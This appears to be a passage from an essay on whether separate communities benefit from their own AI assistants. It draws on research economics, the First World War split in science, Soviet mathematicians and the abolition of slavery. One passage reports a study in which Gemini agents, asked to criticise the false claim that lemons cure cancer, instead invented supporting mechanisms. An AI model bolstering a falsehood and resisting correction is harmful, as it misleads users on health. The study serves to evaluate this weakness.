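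Critics object that the assumptions already imply most of the conclusion. Under those assumptions, a large enough random group can't get stuck, because for any answer short of the best it will include somebody who can improve on it. The group of the best individuals loses because, in a very large pool, its members are all identical. But ten leading cancer specialists will have had ten different careers, and few patients would swap them for ten random passers-by. It is also wrong to assume that somebody in a group can always improve on the current answer, since perhaps none of the passers-by knows any medicine. The solvers are also assumed to want the same thing and to recognise an improvement as soon as they see it, which is least realistic for moral questions.

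The objection about copies is weaker for AI, because a team made entirely of the strongest model does consist of copies. But it is doubtful that another model could make progress where the strongest one is stuck. Models from different companies share many of their mistakes, so Ben may be stuck at Y too.

Even if the theorem applies to AI, it doesn't follow that each community should have its own assistant. One company could run a varied team of models behind a single shared assistant, and everyone would benefit from the models' differences. Separate assistants have an advantage only if communities supply knowledge or aims that such a team would lack.

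*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) tested whether temporary disagreement helps AI agents give up a mistake. Five copies of one model discussed a false claim, such as that eating only lemons cures cancer, as though it were true. After four turns, they received an authoritative correction. In some discussions, whenever the agents' answers became too similar, every agent received an instruction to find a flaw in the consensus. Arman ran each of 31 false claims ten times in every condition.

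| Condition | GPT-4o mini accepted the correction | Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Dissent when answers became too similar | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Dissent at random times | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Five permanent roles, such as sceptic | 35.8% | Not tested |

With GPT-4o mini, temporary dissent helped and permanent roles did harm, which matches the pattern of transient diversity. These results are evidence against the idea that different instructions are enough to make a good team. The timing of the dissent made no clear difference.

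With Gemini, the same message made the agents' answers more varied but did not make the agents more likely to change position. In the responses that Arman classified, Gemini's agents preserved the false claim that lemons cure cancer 94 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-4o mini. When told to find flaws in the claim, Gemini's agents instead proposed a series of biological mechanisms that all supported it.

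Both models are small and old, so newer ones may well do better. The agents only had to accept a correction, which should be easier than finding the truth themselves. The Gemini result suggests that measuring diversity by how different the answers look can be misleading. A community that relied on its assistant to criticise its beliefs could instead receive a series of new arguments for its existing mistake.

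## What the economics of innovation says about dividing research

Economists have long asked whether a society should fund one attempt at a research problem or several. Paying for the same discovery twice is wasteful, because any number of people can use an idea at once. But nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed, so funding only one is risky.

Sealed communities are wasteful in this sense. Suppose a good way of visiting members with dementia costs £50,000 to develop. If ten congregations share what they learn, one can spend the money and the rest can copy the result. If they are sealed, they spend £500,000 between them and may end up with ten versions of the same method.

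Competing firms also repeat each other's failures. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, point out that firms keep quiet about dead ends because they benefit when competitors waste time on the same ones. Congregations have less reason to hide their failures, but they may not bother to write them up.

Researchers can duplicate earlier work even when the results are available. In January 1962, NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a new radiation belt. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and the report on it had been available in English since 1960, as Borjas and Doran recount in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012).

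### Ten attempts at one problem

Suppose that ten communities each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so at least one succeeds about 65 per cent of the time. If the attempts are perfectly correlated, they all succeed or all fail, and the chance of a solution is 10 per cent. Ten communities that get all their ideas from three assistants make at most three independent attempts, so their chance of a solution is at most about 27 per cent.

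These figures are the chance that somebody finds the solution. The average number of communities that end up with it also depends on whether they share it:

| | Communities share solutions | Communities are sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly correlated attempts | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Independent attempts | 6.5 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

A sealed community has a 10 per cent chance whatever the others do, so it gains nothing when they try something different. When attempts are perfectly correlated, sharing is useless because no community has a solution that the others lack. Variety and exchange therefore help only when combined. Real attempts fall between the two rows, but this is the simplest argument for separate assistants with regular exchange.

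### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed budget, each extra attempt weakens the others, but the calculation assumes it doesn't. Suppose the choice is between one project with all the money, which would succeed 40 per cent of the time, and ten independent projects with a tenth of the money each.

| Chance that each small project succeeds | Chance that at least one of the ten succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
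| 5% | 40% |
| 4% | 34% |
| 1% | 10% |

Dividing the budget is worthwhile if each small project has more than about a 5 per cent chance of success. Small projects are likely to meet that threshold when a little money is enough to find out whether an approach works, and unlikely to meet it when each project needs expensive equipment before it can start.

Training a leading AI model from scratch costs a great deal, unlike trying a new way of visiting people, and ten models built on a tenth of the budget each might all be poor. Communities can avoid most of this cost by adding their own instructions or library to an existing model, but this probably adds less variety than training separate models.

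In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) considered when the US Air Force should pay for competing designs of the same system. The case for doing so was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, it was very uncertain which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. It could then build several prototypes and put only the best into production.

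Another option is to make the attempts one after another and stop at the first success. With a 10 per cent chance each time, a series of up to ten attempts also succeeds 65 per cent of the time, but it takes 6.5 attempts on average instead of ten. Later attempts can also learn from earlier ones. But a series may take ten times as long, which matters a lot for a vaccine and less for a hymn book.

### Why competitors choose similar projects

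Researchers who choose their own projects may not produce the variety that would be best for everyone. The sociologist Robert Merton observed that separate teams often make the same discovery independently. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argue that competition makes this duplication too common. In their model, two teams each choose a project, and the more similar the projects, the more correlated their results. Society benefits only from the better result, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward.

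For example, suppose a solution is worth £1 million, each team has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, and they split the money if both succeed. If they use the same method, they succeed or fail together, so they find the solution half the time and each team earns £250,000 on average. If one team switches to an equally promising, independent method, at least one team finds the solution 75 per cent of the time. The switch is worth £250,000 to society, but each team's average earnings rise by only £125,000, because half the benefit goes to the rival. If switching costs £200,000, the team won't do it, even though society would gain.

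Dasgupta and Maskin don't count independent confirmation of a result as duplication. This exception matters for ideas that are hard to test. If two communities reach the same conclusion about prisons by separate routes, the second discovery makes the first more credible, but it wouldn't if both had asked the same assistant.

Mandler (2011) gives another reason for too little variety in research. A scientist who picks the project with the highest expected value will often choose a slight variation on existing work, even when a new line of research would eventually be worth more because it leads to further projects. Less communication between scientists can reduce this problem.

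More competition may still be better than less. According to *The road not taken*, stronger competition between firms increases the variety of projects they develop and reduces duplication, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. This is compatible with Dasgupta and Maskin's result, since a competitive market can produce more variety than a concentrated one and still too little.

### Whether AI users choose to differ

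Competition also gives people who use AI a reason to avoid its most obvious answers. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, modelled producers who all use the same AI tool and earn less when others produce the same thing. They can't change how the tool ranks answers, but they can make it give lower-ranked answers more often, for example by increasing its randomness.

In a simple case, two producers choose between a popular kind of content worth 3 and a less popular kind worth 2. If they choose the same kind, they split its value. A producer with no competitor would always make the popular kind. With two, the stable outcome is for each to make it 80 per cent of the time. Each kind is then worth an average of 1.8 to a producer:

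- popular kind: 3 × (0.2 + 0.8/2) = 1.8
- less popular kind: 2 × (0.8 + 0.2/2) = 1.8

Neither producer can gain by changing its mixture. But the public would be better off if each made the popular kind only 60 per cent of the time. The combined value would then average 3.8, compared with 3.6 under competition and 3 if both always made the popular kind.

Raghavan proved that the pattern holds generally in this model. More competitors produce more variety, but never more than is best for society. Competition loses at most half the value of the best possible outcome.

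To test the model, Raghavan had six small language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name, for example, a fish beginning with S and do worse if others give the same answer. For a single player, Llama 3.1 was the best choice because it gave a valid answer 92 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for Phi-3.5. With more players, Phi-3.5 became the better choice because its valid answers were more varied. In every pairing of models, both kept some users once there were enough players. Changing the model also altered the answers much more than rewording the prompt, so different models can add some variety even though they have a lot in common.

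This gives some hope that a market will support distinctive assistants. However, everyone in the model wants the same thing and loses by resembling the others. In Raghavan's example, teachers who use AI to write homework problems have no reason to avoid the problems other teachers use, unless somebody publishes the solutions online. Similarly, a sermon is no worse because a church in another town heard the same one. Competition may therefore keep advertisers from all using the same ideas but have no such effect on congregations.

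### Ideas made from other ideas

So far, each attempt has aimed at a single solution. In the economist Martin Weitzman's theory of recombinant growth (1998), new ideas come from combining existing ones. Each new idea can be combined with all the earlier ones, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas.

Suppose ten communities have ten ideas each, all different. Each community can make 45 pairs from its own ideas, so if the communities share nothing, they can try 450 pairs in total. If they share everything, they have 100 ideas and 4,950 possible pairs, about 91 per cent of which combine ideas from two communities. If all ten communities had started with the same ten ideas, there would be only 45 possible pairs, even if they shared everything.

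Most pairs of ideas are useless, and someone has to find the useful ones. A small community that gains access to 4,500 new combinations can't try them all. Weitzman concluded that growth may eventually depend less on the supply of possible ideas than on people's capacity to develop them into something usable.

AI could relax this limit when a computer can check the results, as it can for a program or a proof. Testing would then take little effort, and unusual ideas to combine would be more valuable. AI would help much less with combinations that take years to judge, such as a new school curriculum or a new form of marriage.

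### When the First World War divided science

These theories don't show how large the effects are. The best evidence on the harm from separation comes from *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018), which studies the break in scientific exchange that began in 1914. Scientists in the Allied countries lost touch with those in the Central Powers, led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived late, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of their former enemies.

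Iaria and colleagues studied papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. They found that citations of recent research from enemy countries fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations of research from home. Citations of enemy research from before the First World War did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists didn't know about the newer work, rather than refusing to cite it.

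They then compared scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from abroad, such as American biochemists, with scientists in fields that had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the other camp also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

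The war disrupted science in many other ways, but these probably don't explain the result. The result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, who did the most weapons research, and when they allowed for changes specific to each field within each camp. The scientists who relied on foreign research also didn't die at a higher rate.

Separation made research more varied, but this came with a loss of output. The titles of papers from the two camps became less alike, by half a standard deviation relative to papers from the same country. The data end in 1930, so they can't show whether the separate lines of work later produced valuable combinations. They also compare groups of scientists, so they don't measure how much science as a whole lost.

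Scientists who had relied on the most cited 1 per cent of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. If this carries over to AI, a tailored assistant could include nearly all outside ideas and still do considerable harm by leaving out the few best. Its makers might not know which ideas those were, since Iaria and colleagues could identify the top papers only by how often later scientists cited them.

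### When Soviet mathematicians arrived in the West

The end of the Soviet Union provides the opposite experiment, because it brought Soviet and American mathematicians into contact after decades apart. From 1922, Soviet mathematicians worked largely in isolation. The authorities opened their foreign letters, and they needed special permission to publish abroad. The two groups came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 for every American paper on statistics.

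After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Some Americans benefited immediately. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, helped him, because Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

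This is what we would hope for from communities that had developed separately, but Borjas and Doran found no such benefit in the overall figures. They compared American mathematicians whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialities to those whose work did not. They estimated that complete overlap reduced an American's output by 0.13 papers a year after 1992. Over 17 years that is about 2.2 papers, or a third of what the average American mathematician published. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, and they found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole grew substantially.

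Borjas and Doran think the new arrivals displaced people who would otherwise have published, because jobs, journal space and the attention of leading researchers were all limited. They don't conclude that the Americans learned nothing. The number of papers is also a poor measure of discovery, because it stays the same when a better theorem replaces a mediocre one.

Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, found clearer signs that ideas had spread. They excluded papers with Soviet authors and compared fields of theoretical mathematics where the Soviets had been strong with fields where they had been weak. After 1990, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in the strong fields and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the weak ones. After further adjustments, teams grew about 8 per cent more in the strong fields.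 Researchers in those fields also cited more Soviet work and became more specialised.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that there was suddenly more to know, so each person mastered a smaller part and needed collaborators for the rest. The same pattern appeared in Japanese journals even though few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan, so competition for jobs is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

An assistant that had read both literatures could have told Diaconis about the Soviet work much earlier, but it wouldn't have created more jobs, journal space or time to read. So when separated communities meet, some of the benefit depends on whether they have the capacity to absorb each other's work. Regular exchange would probably be easier to handle than 70 years of mathematics all at once.

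### Many states and one community of scholars

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that Europe between about 1500 and 1700 benefited from being divided politically but not intellectually. In his account, no ruler could suppress an idea everywhere, because its author could move to a rival state or publish there. Galileo's last major book came out in Leiden in 1638, after the Inquisition had put him under house arrest. Meanwhile, scholars across the continent, who called their community the Republic of Letters, wrote to each other and read the same books, often in Latin, so a writer who left one country kept the same audience.

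If Mokyr is right, Europe is the leading historical example of the second arrangement. The AI equivalent would be a world where no single company or government could remove an idea from every assistant, and where people regularly used what other communities had found.

Other historians explain Europe's success differently. Kenneth Pomeranz emphasises coal and the resources of the Americas, and Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap energy made it profitable to invent machines in Britain. India and Southeast Asia also had many rival states for long periods but did not industrialise first. Mokyr can reply that they had no equivalent of the Republic of Letters, but with only one successful case, it is hard to tell which of Europe's unusual features mattered. Political division also led to terrible wars, and that harm has to be weighed against any benefit to science.

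### The cost of working with people who differ

People with different knowledge can combine more ideas but find it harder to understand each other. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues model this paradox in *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*. Everyone in the model has the same limited capacity to learn. A specialist can use all of it on one subject, while somebody who learns ten subjects can give each only a tenth. Specialists collectively know more than generalists, but two specialists in different subjects share no knowledge and struggle to work together.

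As with guilds, specialising suits a large community better than a small one. A doctor in a small town has to know a little about many diseases, whereas a doctor in New York can specialise in part of the kidney because other specialists cover the rest.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe mixed evidence from real groups. One review found that teams with more varied educations and occupations were more innovative, but that variety in race and sex was weakly associated with less innovation. In a forecasting contest, diversity helped larger teams perform better but made smaller ones perform worse. In a laboratory experiment by Weber and Camerer, small "firms" each developed a private vocabulary for their task, and their performance suffered when two of them merged. Studies of successful papers and patents don't capture this kind of harm, because failed collaborations seldom produce a paper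 or patent.

AI could make it easier or harder for communities to borrow ideas from each other. If a union's assistant explained a hospital's methods in the union's own terms, the union would find it easier to borrow them. But if each assistant teaches its users a different vocabulary, communities may struggle to understand each other, as Weber and Camerer's merged firms did. Translating between communities is therefore an important use for tailored assistants, and it doesn't require the communities' members to become more alike.

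### Whether AI narrows the range of scientific topics

Scientists' use of AI provides some direct evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI had more successful careers, but AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent reduction in the range of topics studied and a 22 per cent reduction in scientists' engagement with each other's work. AI-assisted research tended to move towards the topics with the most data.

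*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that papers using AI were more novel on average, both in how they combined earlier work and in what they studied, and that other scientists cited them more. The size of the benefit depended on how researchers used AI. Papers that adapted AI to a field's needs did especially well on new objects of study and citations.

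These results don't necessarily conflict. If a hundred research groups leave a hundred old topics for the same ten new ones, every paper may be novel while the range of topics shrinks. The chance that somebody solves a problem depends more on that range than on the novelty of each paper, because groups that work on the same topic are likely to fail together.

Both studies found associations, which may arise because ambitious scientists are more likely to adopt AI. The first also covers several eras of AI, so much of what it measures is not the effect of chatbots. Neither study shows whether scientists would work on a wider range of topics if each field had its own assistant. If scientists choose topics that have plenty of data, different models might not help much, because every model would be most useful on the same well-documented topics. Collecting data on neglected topics might do more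 to widen the range of research.

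## How good moral ideas are recognised

In most of the models so far, people can see which solution is better. Players of the remedy game saw a score after every turn, and on most rugged landscapes a solution is equally good for everyone who finds it. Moral ideas have no score that everyone accepts, so a community that hears about its neighbours' new practice has to decide what counts as an improvement.

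Suppose two communities each try ten ways of disciplining children and keep the one that does best by their own standards. Scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and about two thirds of methods score between −1 and 1. The best of ten then scores about 1.54 on average. The first community recommends its favourite to the second, which tries it and switches only if the results are better by its own standard.

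| How the two standards compare | Average score of the recommended method, by the second community's standard | Second community's average score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.54 | 1.87 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 1.59 |
| Opposite | −1.54 | 1.54 |

If the two communities have identical standards, the recommendation is worth as much to the second community as ten more trials of its own. If their standards are unrelated, it is worth only one more trial, because the neighbours' choice is no better for the second community than a random one. Copying that choice without testing it would then lower the second community's average score from 1.54 to 0.

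The second community would learn more by asking its neighbours about all ten methods. If the neighbours described the results in enough detail, it could apply its own standard to 20 methods and reach 1.87, however much the two communities disagreed about which results were good. An assistant that passes on only its community's verdicts would leave out these descriptions, which are the most useful part to people with other values.

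Slaveholders judged slavery a success by their own standards, and abolition required people to adopt different ones. The example treats each community's standard as fixed, so it leaves out the harder question of what could give a community good reason to change it.

### Argument, testimony and experience

Arguments spread easily, and AI assistants can supply any number of them, but people reason with the biases they already have. In the Prindle Institute interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, the philosopher gives the example of Nicolas de Condorcet, who opposed slavery in the 1780s. Condorcet thought that women should have equal rights immediately. He agreed that slavery also violated people's rights, but he worried about the economy and the owners' fortunes, and his plan would have kept most people born into slavery at that time enslaved for decades.

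Anderson thinks that moral principles are rules that everyone living under them could accept. Whether people can accept a rule is partly a question of fact, and the people it burdens have evidence that a philosopher lacks. American slaveholders argued at length that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not move south to become slaves.

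The direction in which people fled is about as close as moral evidence comes to a visible result, because outsiders could see it without first agreeing on a theory of happiness. But this kind of evidence is available only when those affected can leave or speak. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, gives the example of chickens, which humans kill at about 200 million a day. Chickens can't leave or protest, and neither can people who don't exist yet.

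John Stuart Mill proposed a more general way of collecting evidence from experience. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society should let people try different "experiments of living", as long as they did not injure others, so that they could find out what each way of life was worth. Mill had been through such an experiment himself. His father brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who judged everything by its effect on the sum of happiness. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about, realised that he would not, and became depressed. Reading poetry helped him recover, and he later revised Bentham's account of happiness.

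Mill defended the Mormons' right to practise polygamy, which he detested, provided that dissatisfied members were free to leave. But as Forethought recounts, the American government put the Mormon Church under intense pressure until 1890, when the Church's president had a revelation that plural marriage should stop. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but it is hard to tell whether they learned that it was wrong or only that practising it was dangerous.

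Somebody also has to interpret an experiment in living. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher compares ethics to a technology, which people developed because their limited sympathy for each other made it hard to live together. On his view, a moral change is progress if it solves such problems better, so people can recognise progress without knowing what a perfect morality would be. In later work, Kitcher adds that a problem is real if people would agree that it is after a well-informed discussion that included everyone affected. A sealed community would find this test hard to meet, because its practices may harm people outside it.

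Fear can also keep people from recognising a good idea. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that people extend moral concern to outsiders more readily when they feel safe, and withdraw it when they see signs of disease or violent competition. Anderson describes a related problem in politics in *Can We Talk?*: people resist looking at the facts when they hear a rival group's moral concern as an attack on their own standing. A community may therefore reject a good idea because of who suggested it.

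### The abolition of slavery

Opposition to slavery began with scattered dissenters and became a nearly worldwide consensus. Quakers, a small Protestant sect with close ties across the Atlantic, were prominent among the early opponents, but many leading Quakers in Philadelphia still owned slaves when Benjamin Lay published an attack on Quaker slave-keepers in 1737. They soon disowned him. In 1758 Philadelphia's Quakers began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 they required members to free the slaves they had.

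Lay also drew on ideas from outside Quakerism. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* points to the influence of the ancient Cynics, Greek philosophers who flouted convention in public. Lay knew of them from a history of philosophy, and his protests combined Quaker religion with their kind of public provocation.

The idea then had to reach people who were not Quakers. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, argues that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the conditions for a small group to begin campaigning in the late 1780s for Britain to abolish its slave trade. Nine of the 12 founders of the group's committee were Quakers. Quakers did not sit in Parliament, so the campaign relied on Anglicans such as William Wilberforce to speak there.

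HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how quickly the campaign against the slave trade grew. Within a few years, pamphlets, poems and sermons on the subject were widespread, local groups were flooding Parliament with petitions, and people of different classes and religions were boycotting sugar grown by slaves, which they could do without accepting Quaker theology. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his life story in 1789 and travelled around Britain to promote it, so readers no longer depended on slaveholders' accounts of how slaves felt.

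John Newton's life suggests that private reflection would not have been enough for people to recognise that the slave trade was wrong. Newton captained slave ships and was deeply religious, but he had no scruples about the trade at the time, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

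Opposition to abolition came partly from people who profited from slavery and partly from people who feared any reform. A conservative backlash against the French Revolution halted the British campaign for some years. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, after persistent campaigning at home and resistance by slaves in the colonies. Slavery lasted longer in the American South. The legal scholar David Richards argues that repression of free speech deprived the South of reasonable public discussion of slavery's evils. The arguments against slavery were familiar elsewhere by then, so the South mainly needed a chance to hear them.

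This account explains how the idea spread, but not whether it was right. We grew up after the abolitionists had won, so our agreement with them is unsurprising. In the abstract of a talk at Ohio State University, Anderson asks how we can know that abolition was a case of moral learning without assuming that our present beliefs are correct.

She told the Prindle Institute that part of her answer is to look at how people reached the conclusion. Medical researchers trust trials more when neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug, because this removes a known source of bias. Powerful people are biased in favour of rules that suit them, so moral conclusions deserve more confidence when less powerful people have been able to criticise those rules, and to disrupt business as usual if nobody listens.

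The test is not foolproof. Anderson treats the organised opposition of hundreds of thousands of people as strong evidence that a practice is unacceptable, but hundreds of thousands of Americans also organised to ban alcohol. Her argument is more convincing when she turns to what happened after abolition. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) compares how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States worked out what free labour meant in practice. In each case, former slaves took part in the dispute, and this led to more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have produced. Even people who were right about slavery needed help from those who had lived under it to work out what should replace it.

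Evidence plays a smaller part in other explanations of abolition. According to The New York Review of Books, Kwame Anthony Appiah attributes the end of the British slave trade, duelling and Chinese footbinding to a rapid change in what people thought honourable. If Appiah is right, contact between communities matters for a different reason, which is that shame affects only people who care what others think of them.

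Abolition fits the second arrangement fairly well on any of these explanations. The Quakers were separate enough to develop an unpopular view but had enough contact with outsiders to spread it. However, this is only one case, and people remember it because they agree with the result. Eighteenth-century Britain and America had many other sects with unusual moral ideas, most of which never gained wide acceptance.

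### Gaus's dilemma

Working out what a just society would look like is harder than knowing what to end, as abolitionists did, because a society's institutions affect each other. In *The tyranny of the ideal*, Gaus (2016) treats this as a search on a rugged landscape where higher points are more just societies. He argues that only people in a diverse society can reasonably hope to understand an ideal one.

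Gaus (2018) illustrates the difficulty with a society that can run each of four things (public goods, private goods, incomes and employment) by market, bureaucracy or democratic vote, which gives 81 possible combinations. At present, bureaucracy runs public goods and markets run the rest, and a democratic socialist rates this arrangement 50 out of 100. The socialist's ideal, rated 100, uses democratic votes for everything except private goods.

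Holding votes on public goods would be a step towards the ideal, but it might lower the rating to 40 because the rich would sway the votes. Putting officials in charge of incomes might raise the rating to 60, but it would take society further from the ideal. The socialist has to choose between making society more just now and moving towards an ideal that nobody has seen working.

A person with a different perspective may not face this choice, because they might see official control of incomes as a natural stage on the way to democratic control. For them, the immediate improvement would also lead towards the ideal. Gaus concludes that people with a single perspective tend to get stuck, and that others can sometimes show them a way forward. But people who see things differently enough to help may also have such different standards that nobody listens to them. An evangelical Christian may think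 a radical atheist is wicked, and the atheist may think the Christian is mad, so neither will take the other's discoveries seriously.

Gaus's solution is to let ideas travel through intermediaries. The evangelical may listen to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist. Opposition to slavery took a similar route from Quakers through Anglicans to Parliament. However, such chains lose many ideas. If each person picks up three in ten of the next one's useful ideas, fewer than three in a hundred will get from one end to the other. A society therefore needs many chains, and people in the middle who are willing to talk to both sides.

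For the same reason, Gaus rejects the proposal that people who disagree about morality should divide into like-minded communities. Members could live by their own view of justice but would lose touch with the people most likely to improve it. Gaus prefers overlapping groups. For example, a professor may expect strict standards of evidence from colleagues at the university but not from the pastor at church. If the professor uses a different assistant in each place, ideas from each community may reach the other. A single assistant tailored to the professor's whole life would make this less likely.

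People in overlapping groups also share some rules, and they can improve these rules by reinterpreting them. When Gaus was a boy, the accepted rule allowed parents to hit their children, but not too violently. Some parents then took a stricter view of what counted as violence. They did not have to win an argument about first principles, because they were appealing to a rule their neighbours already accepted. A mother could once smack her child in a supermarket without attracting much notice, but she would now be breaking a basic rule.

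### Whether everyone would eventually agree

People could learn from each other for centuries and still disagree. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would all arrive at the same correct values. They compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

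Their main evidence is that many disagreements survive education and debate. Some people think fairness means equal shares, while others would divide things by need, effort or rank. Communities also disagree about whether an experiment, a sacred text or the advice of elders counts as a good reason. People can't easily tell which of their own rules are important, because breaking a pointless rule may bring the same disapproval as breaking a vital one.

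Leibo and colleagues would therefore ask how people who disagree can live together, instead of searching for the right values. They want communities to be able to adapt AI systems to their own norms, within limits set by the wider society. Their argument for tailored assistants does not depend on whether the assistants help anyone discover anything.

The evidence doesn't refute the axiom, because the axiom is about ideal conditions that no real debate has met. But believers in convergence can always blame a disagreement on poor conditions, which makes their view hard to test. What people would agree on after a million years of reflection may not matter much to anyone choosing an AI policy for the next ten years.

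Slavery is a harder case for Leibo and colleagues. They accept that a society can be stable when people obey rules they reject, out of fear or habit. Many slave societies lasted for centuries this way. They argue that their view is not relativism, since researchers can rigorously study ways of managing conflict, and coexistence often relies on widely shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They can object that slavery causes conflict, but a slave might reply that the conflict was not the main thing wrong with it.

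Those who expect moral views to converge cite history. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that the long trend towards liberal values is evidence that people are gradually recognising moral facts. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) replies with a dialogue in which one speaker observes that Western countries all arrived at the same values, such as emancipation, free speech and decolonisation, and the other points out that these countries had spent the previous five hundred years colonising.

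The countries also influenced each other. Britain, for example, pressed many others to abolish slavery. By the formula for correlated errors, 20 countries whose errors had a correlation of 0.8 would count as only 1.2 independent ones. Conclusions reached independently would be much better evidence, which is one of the stronger reasons for communities' assistants to differ.

A 2023 book, *Moral Teleology*, argues that certain mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement. Forethought doubts that past progress is a reliable guide. Liberal values may have spread because of accidents of history, because they suited industrial economies, or because trade rewarded conformity, and these causes may not continue. Protest and persuasion helped oppressed groups who could speak for themselves, but may do little for animals such as chickens, which cannot.

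A different reply is that moral facts exist whether or not people come to agree on them. The usual objection is that evolution gave us our moral intuitions because they helped our ancestors survive, so the intuitions are poor evidence of moral truth. One response is that we didn't evolve to learn particle physics either, yet nobody thinks evolution has discredited it (Prindle Institute, 2022). The comparison is limited because ethicists, unlike physicists, can't check their intuitions with instruments. Immanuel Kant instead based objective answers to moral questions on what any rational being must accept.

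Present agreement may also be misleading. Forethought compares people to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People with different theories of well-being all favour better health today, because health is useful for almost anything, but they may want very different things once everyone is healthy and rich. Forethought adds that people may then consult superintelligent advisers with different training and personalities, which could increase their disagreement.

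These views imply different meanings of moral discovery:

| View | What a moral discovery is | What separate communities can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral facts | Learning something that was true before anyone believed it | Independent conclusions that can confirm each other |
| Rational people would converge | Finding a principle that everyone would accept after enough reflection | Objections that others would not have thought of |
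| Morality solves problems of living together (Anderson, Kitcher) | Finding an arrangement that works better for the people who live under it | Trials of different arrangements |
| Disagreement is permanent (Leibo and colleagues) | Inventing a rule or institution that lets people who disagree live in peace | Norms that suit their members, and practice in dealing with outsiders |

On the first three views, separation is useful only if communities learn about each other's moral ideas. On the last, communities need shared courts and habits of compromise but can otherwise leave each other's morals alone.

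### What moral exploration would require

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-author of Forethought's essay, thinks we are still far from the moral truth. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, their descendants would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he warns against value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes entrenched for a very long time. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* summarises his alternative as a "morally exploratory world" that keeps as many options open as possible.

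MacAskill recommends more cultural and intellectual diversity, free speech, and political experiments such as charter cities, which have their own laws. He also favours fairly free migration, because where people choose to move is some evidence of which society is better. Slaves who escaped to the North provided this kind of evidence.

To discover good moral ideas, separate communities would need to try different ways of living, stay able to change course, let dissatisfied members leave, and let outsiders find out how things went. A hundred communities, each with its own assistant, would explore very little if they all lived in much the same way or if nobody could leave.

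Some communities will not want to explore. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that promoting open-minded values is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which requires tolerating people who are closed-minded and wary of moral risk. Pushing them to explore may cause resentment and resistance. Protecting the right to leave and to speak, without requiring anyone to be curious, partly answers this objection. A community that keeps its old ways can still contribute to exploration, because other communities can compare their results with its results.

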